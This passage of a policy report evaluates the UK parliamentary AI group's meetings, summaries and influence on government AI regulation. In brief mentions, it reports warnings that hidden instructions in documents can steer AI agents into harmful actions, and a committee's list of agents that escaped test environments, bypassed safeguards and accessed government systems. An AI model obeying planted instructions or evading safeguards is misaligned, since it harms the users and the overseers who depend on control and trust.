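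The last speaker, Hugh Eaton, was an army reservist and Ministry of Defence adviser who had worked for Microsoft. He questioned how the government would carry out the Clifford plan, saying that 44 of its 50 recommendations had gone to one of the smallest departments. He also doubted that armed forces could always keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person approves each decision to attack. He argued that an enemy with fewer scruples might act at machine speed, so "some principles need to be revisited".

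The summary turns this into almost the opposite proposal. Its action points include ethical rules in defence that ensure human oversight of decisions, and they don't mention Eaton's doubt. The findings also recommend that the government support open-source AI, whose code or models others can reuse, although none of the six printed statements proposes this. Someone may have raised it in the discussion, which the brief omits. Readers who rely on the ten-part list of findings could easily mistake the rapporteur's additions for the speakers' evidence.

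### January 2026: the next wave of AI

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, addressed the group online on 26 January 2026. He had recently left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and was executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs. LeCun argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were good at handling text but unsuitable for the physical world. He expected a different kind of AI to bring general abilities to video, sensors and robots within a few years. AMI Labs was working on such systems, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast.

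Part of LeCun's argument is out of date. By late 2026, general-purpose language models could control simulated robots with some success, and models had advanced quickly without the change of design he expected. That change may still come, but language models have proved more adaptable than he suggested.

LeCun also made a political argument that does not depend on his technical one. He expected AI assistants to become people's main source of information, and thought it dangerous for a few American or Chinese companies to control them. He therefore proposed that other governments jointly support open-source AI. Each country could help train a shared model while keeping its data at home. He wanted governments to regulate uses that affect people's lives but leave research alone, because heavy rules would favour the large companies best able to comply.

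The other speakers recorded in APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) dealt with more specific subjects. Viv Kendon, a physicist at the University of Strathclyde, compared quantum computing to ordinary computing in the 1980s. She saw little evidence so far that it would greatly improve AI, though she thought it might speed up training. She recommended funding for basic science and for storing data in the UK.

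Mihaela van der Schaar of the University of Cambridge wanted the NHS to become a testing ground for AI agents that help decide when and how to treat patients. The agents would first try out decisions on simulated patients. She argued that this makes AI easier to govern because people can test and audit its decisions before anyone acts on them. She also asked regulators to let medical AI keep learning after approval, under continuous monitoring.

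Bob De Caux, of the software company IFS, was more cautious about agents. He warned that hidden instructions in documents or web pages could cause an agent to take harmful actions, and that staff might trust agents too much. He wanted every important agent to have a named operator, a record of its actions and a system for reporting incidents. Van der Schaar's simulations would help with some of these risks but would not by themselves settle who is responsible when an agent fails.

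Mark Taylor of the law firm Osborne Clarke recommended wider use of synthetic data, which is computer-generated to resemble real records. It could protect privacy and fill gaps in real data, but models trained too heavily on other models' output may no longer reflect reality. Taylor asked for clearer copyright law and suggested simpler rules for synthetic data.

The brief draws five "strategic priorities" for the UK from the evidence: using AI agents in important sectors, building up data, investing in computing, governing autonomous systems, and improving skills. None of the five includes LeCun's main proposal, government support for open-source AI. The brief also contrasts language models with the agents it says will replace them, whereas De Caux told the meeting that agents are usually built around a language model.

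The summary reports that most speakers saw AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as longer-term concerns. It warns against letting "speculative future risks" distract from current policy. None of the five printed statements discusses either subject, so readers cannot see who held this view or why. No speaker on the panel came from an organisation that specialises in the risks of advanced AI, although two such organisations were on the advisory board by June.

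### Comparison with a select committee

The group's main strength is that it publishes long statements from a wide range of speakers, so anyone can check the summaries against them. The meetings also give parliamentarians direct access to prominent researchers and, in February 2024, to a minister.

The range of speakers still has gaps. The January 2025 meeting was partly about welfare, but no speaker represented benefit claimants or public-sector trade unions. Four of the six speakers came from organisations that sell AI products or services, and they tended to recommend that the government use more such products and services.

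Six statements in 90 minutes also leave little time to test figures such as Astall's. A select committee can return to a subject over many sessions. In July 2026, the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked three ministers 43 questions in the final panel of its inquiry into AI and work, numbered 195 to 237 in the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, is also a member of the AI group.

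The government has no duty to reply to the AI group. By contrast, when the Lords select committee on AI reported in 2018, two departments and the Office for AI responded formally in the UK Government's *AI in the UK*. A minister can respond in person at one of the group's meetings, as Bhatti did, but he had volunteered to attend.

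## Has the group changed UK policy on AI?

There is little evidence that the AI group has changed any particular government policy. Even in the areas where it seems most likely to have influenced policy, other explanations fit the evidence better. The group has brought ministers, regulators and companies into contact with parliamentarians, which is easier to document.

### What its leaders have argued for

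Clement-Jones has the clearest position of the group's leaders. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 he called for a "cross-sector framework", meaning one law covering AI across the economy, and accused the government of abandoning a manifesto commitment. He cited Ada Lovelace Institute research which found that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. According to the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament (2026), he also attacked the government's plans for "sandboxes", in which companies test products under relaxed rules. He feared ministers could use a successful trial to switch off a law permanently. On copyright, he argued that 274 licensing agreements between content owners and AI developers disproved the claim that legal licensing was impossible.

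Gardner has spoken in more general terms. At a briefing with regulators in June 2026, she called AI governance one of the defining policy challenges of the time and said that people would not necessarily adopt AI unless they trusted it. *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's account of the briefing, also reports that she presented effective regulation as helping innovation. These remarks do not show whether she thinks effective regulation needs a new law.

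Metcalfe's questions as an MP show an interest in safety testing. In November 2023 he asked Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister at the Bletchley summit, whether an AI model could learn from the government's tests and so help a "bad actor". *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, records the exchange. Three months later Metcalfe chaired the group's meeting with Saqib Bhatti, the minister who defended voluntary rules. Neither the exchange nor the meeting shows whether Metcalfe supports legislation.

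Andersen closed the June 2026 briefing by arguing that consumer trust makes innovation possible. She thought AI would be adopted anyway, so the question was how consumers could benefit most from it. The priorities she wrote up as rapporteur in January 2026 are weaker evidence of her own opinions, because she was writing for the group. The group's 2017 call for investment in companies that own valuable intellectual property is also weaker evidence. Intellectual property is the Centre's old speciality, so the call fits its interests, but the rapporteur was another researcher at the Centre.

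On new legislation, Clement-Jones has gone well beyond what the other three said on these occasions. There is more agreement about trust. He told an event in 2025 that privacy was "a precondition for sustainable AI adoption", which is close to what Gardner and Andersen said about trust a year later.

### A test for influence

A convincing case of influence would need a dated recommendation by the group, a later policy that matches it, a document linking the two, and no stronger rival explanation. The linking document is hard to find because the government has no duty to reply to an APPG, and an official may have used a report without saying so. Without that document, the case depends on timing and resemblance, and many organisations were making similar proposals about AI.

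### The Minister for AI and the bodies of 2018

The group's December 2017 recommendation passes the first two parts of the test. It called for a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, and the government now has one. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament of 12 October, comes from the Cabinet Office and lists Narayan as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

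But this arrangement came nearly nine years after the proposal, and ministers had AI in their titles before 2026. Viscount Camrose, for example, became minister for AI and intellectual property in the science and technology department in 2023. The job also differs from the one the group proposed, which was to coordinate a set of new public bodies. In 2026, a taskforce under Lord Vallance, reporting to the prime minister, leads the government's wider work on AI.

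Narayan did not mention the group in the statement, which is mainly about cyber attacks, fraud and AI agents that act beyond their instructions. Those concerns are reason enough for an AI minister at the centre of government, and they are much more recent than the group's proposal.

The other bodies in the 2017 report are weaker evidence of the group's influence. The government was already setting them up when the group reported, so the report cannot have been their origin. A review for the government by Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had recommended an AI council in October 2017. The AI Sector Deal, an agreement between government and industry published in April 2018, covered some of the same subjects as the group's calls for action, including skills and data, but it also drew on the Hall and Pesenti review.

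### Regulation and the missing AI bill

The Conservative government's 2023 white paper only partly matches the group's call for regulation a year earlier, because it left the developers of the most capable models to cooperate voluntarily. The group's meeting with Bhatti could not have affected the government's response to the white paper consultation, because the government had already published it (APPG AI, 2024).

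Labour promised more in its first King's Speech, in July 2024, when the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. According to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, people had expected a draft bill by the end of that year, but none appeared. In June 2025, Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, citing *The Guardian*, reported a delay of at least a year while ministers prepared a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, included no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

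Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who replied to the June 2026 debate, defended the change. She said AI has so many uses that each sector's regulators should usually deal with it at the point of use, since they understand the risks there. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a former vice-chair of the AI group, asked what would happen in areas with no competent regulator.

The government's position moved somewhat in the autumn:

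- On 23 September the AI minister wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee. In the letter, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".
- On 12 October he went further. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). His statement to Parliament that day proposed to work through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the Lords, and raised the possibility of reporting near misses involving AI.
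- On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to that bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Consultation and secondary legislation will follow.

The amendment may be more important than it sounds. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a commentary for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) argued that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

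Clement-Jones still does not have the law he wants. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI, the most advanced models. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to those models if it passed one. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), the Press Association's report of the same remarks, quoted him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. As of early December 2026, the government has no plan for a general AI bill, though it may gain some powers over AI through the cyber bill.

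The group may have influenced one part of the autumn measures, Narayan's plans for incidents and near misses. They resemble two earlier proposals. At the February 2024 meeting, Zoe Webster of BT asked for mandatory reporting by AI developers, and in January 2026 Bob De Caux of IFS proposed a system for reporting incidents with AI agents. However, these were individual speakers' proposals, and a series of real incidents is a much stronger explanation for the plans. In its November 2026 report, the Commons business committee listed agents that had broken out of test environments, bypassed safeguards and accessed government systems. After such events, the government would probably have considered incident reporting without the group's advice.

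### Growth zones and technology sovereignty

The group's 2026 meetings on AI growth zones and technology sovereignty were about policies the government already had. Growth zones came from the Clifford plan of January 2025, more than a year before the group met to discuss them on 9 March 2026. The group's questions for that meeting included what problems the zones were "designed to solve".

The sovereignty meeting, planned for 18 May, was about which parts of AI technology the UK should control. On 4 June Lloyd told the Lords that the government had launched a fund for developing AI in Britain. Seventeen days is too short for ministers to have designed and launched a fund in response to one meeting. Parliament had also taken up the subject before the group did. Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026) records that Gardner spoke in a debate on it on 10 March.

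The meetings could still affect how the government runs the zones or spends the fund. For that, the group would need to make a specific, dated proposal, but the programme contains only questions.

### The officers' other roles

Clement-Jones holds so many other positions that it would be hard to credit the group even if the government adopted his ideas. He chaired the Lords select committee on AI in 2017–18 while leading the AI group. Policy Connect lists him as a co-chair of another APPG's inquiry into ethical AI in 2023. The business magazine Fortune reports that he has also introduced his own bill on automated decisions by public authorities, and quotes him in favour of moving faster towards international standards.

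He made a similar point about himself at the 2025 privacy event. According to APPG AI's transcript, he said that in the Lords, through successive data protection bills and "through the APPG on AI", he had argued for public trust. The group was probably the weakest of these three routes, since a minister must reply to an amendment to a bill, and an amendment can change the law.

Metcalfe's second route was the Commons science committee. He and Dawn Butler were both members when it questioned Clifford in November 2023. Clifford described the Bletchley agreements to them in detail, including one by nine leading AI developers to let governments test their next models before release.

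The same overlap exists today. Five of the 11 members of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee are on the AI group's list of members: Byrne, Dan Aldridge, Sarah Edwards, Alison Griffiths and Leigh Ingham. The committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models for testing, require incident reports or halt a release.

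Those five MPs may have learned something useful at the group's meetings. But MPs who care about AI are likely to join both bodies, so the overlap would exist even if the group had no effect on them. The report's subject, the safety of the most advanced systems, is also evidence against the group's influence, because the group has planned no meeting mainly about it for 2026 or 2027.

The debate of 4 June 2026 was a natural place to cite the group's work. Four people from its current lists spoke, and none of them mentioned it:

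- Clement-Jones asked for a cross-sector law.
- Lord Taylor of Warwick, an honorary vice-chair, wanted a compulsory system for vetting powerful new models before release.
- Lord Tarassenko, a member, proposed turning the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, into an independent statutory one.
- Baroness Uddin, the other honorary vice-chair, asked whether ministers had compared the costs and benefits of their approach. She praised the work of two APPGs, on digital identity and on cyber security.

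One debate shows that people connected with the group campaign for different measures in their own names, but it cannot show how often parliamentarians cite the group. In the Commons, another member, Iqbal Mohamed, opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Butler chaired it, so she took no part in the argument.

### Access to ministers and regulators

The better claim for the group is that it informs its members and gives outsiders a way to meet people in power, and some evidence for this comes from outside the Centre. The DRCF, which brings together the regulators for competition, communications, financial services and data protection, has confirmed that it held the June 2026 breakfast briefing jointly with the group. All four regulators sent senior staff, and the audience included parliamentarians, companies, academics and civil society organisations.

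Most of what the regulators said supported the present system. Charlotte Clark of the Financial Conduct Authority preferred established rules, such as financial firms' duty to protect their customers, to new ones written for AI. Cristina Luna-Esteban of Ofcom, the communications regulator, stressed that the risks differ between sectors. Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority said companies remain legally responsible for what their AI agents say and do. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) did not want unnecessary burdens on business but warned against a "rush to market".

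Two weeks earlier, Clement-Jones had told the Lords that the existing frameworks were not sufficient. In the briefing, the people who apply the rules gave parliamentarians a serious case against his view. This was useful, and it suggests that the group does not exist only to promote its co-chair's opinions.

The ICO had used the group in a similar way a year before. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, launched his office's strategy on AI and biometrics at the group's privacy event in the Commons. The published brief gives both 12 May and 5 June 2025 as the date, but its details of the breakfast launch support 5 June. The strategy included a statutory code of practice for organisations that deploy AI, and closer oversight of police use of facial recognition. It was already finished, so the discussion that morning came too late to shape it.

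Companies and professional bodies also get access. APPG AI's brief includes a photograph from the group's March 2025 meeting on digital governance, showing Clement-Jones and Gardner with the chief executive of the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, and senior privacy staff from BT and GE HealthCare. When Bhatti appeared in 2024, BT and Cognizant could put their views directly to a minister, and he answered them immediately.

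Attendance does not show whether anyone acted differently afterwards. Neither the regulators nor Bhatti announced a change of policy as a result of these meetings. A parliamentary question or amendment that drew on one of the briefings would be better evidence, but the DRCF's account names only one of the parliamentarians present, the host, Gardner.
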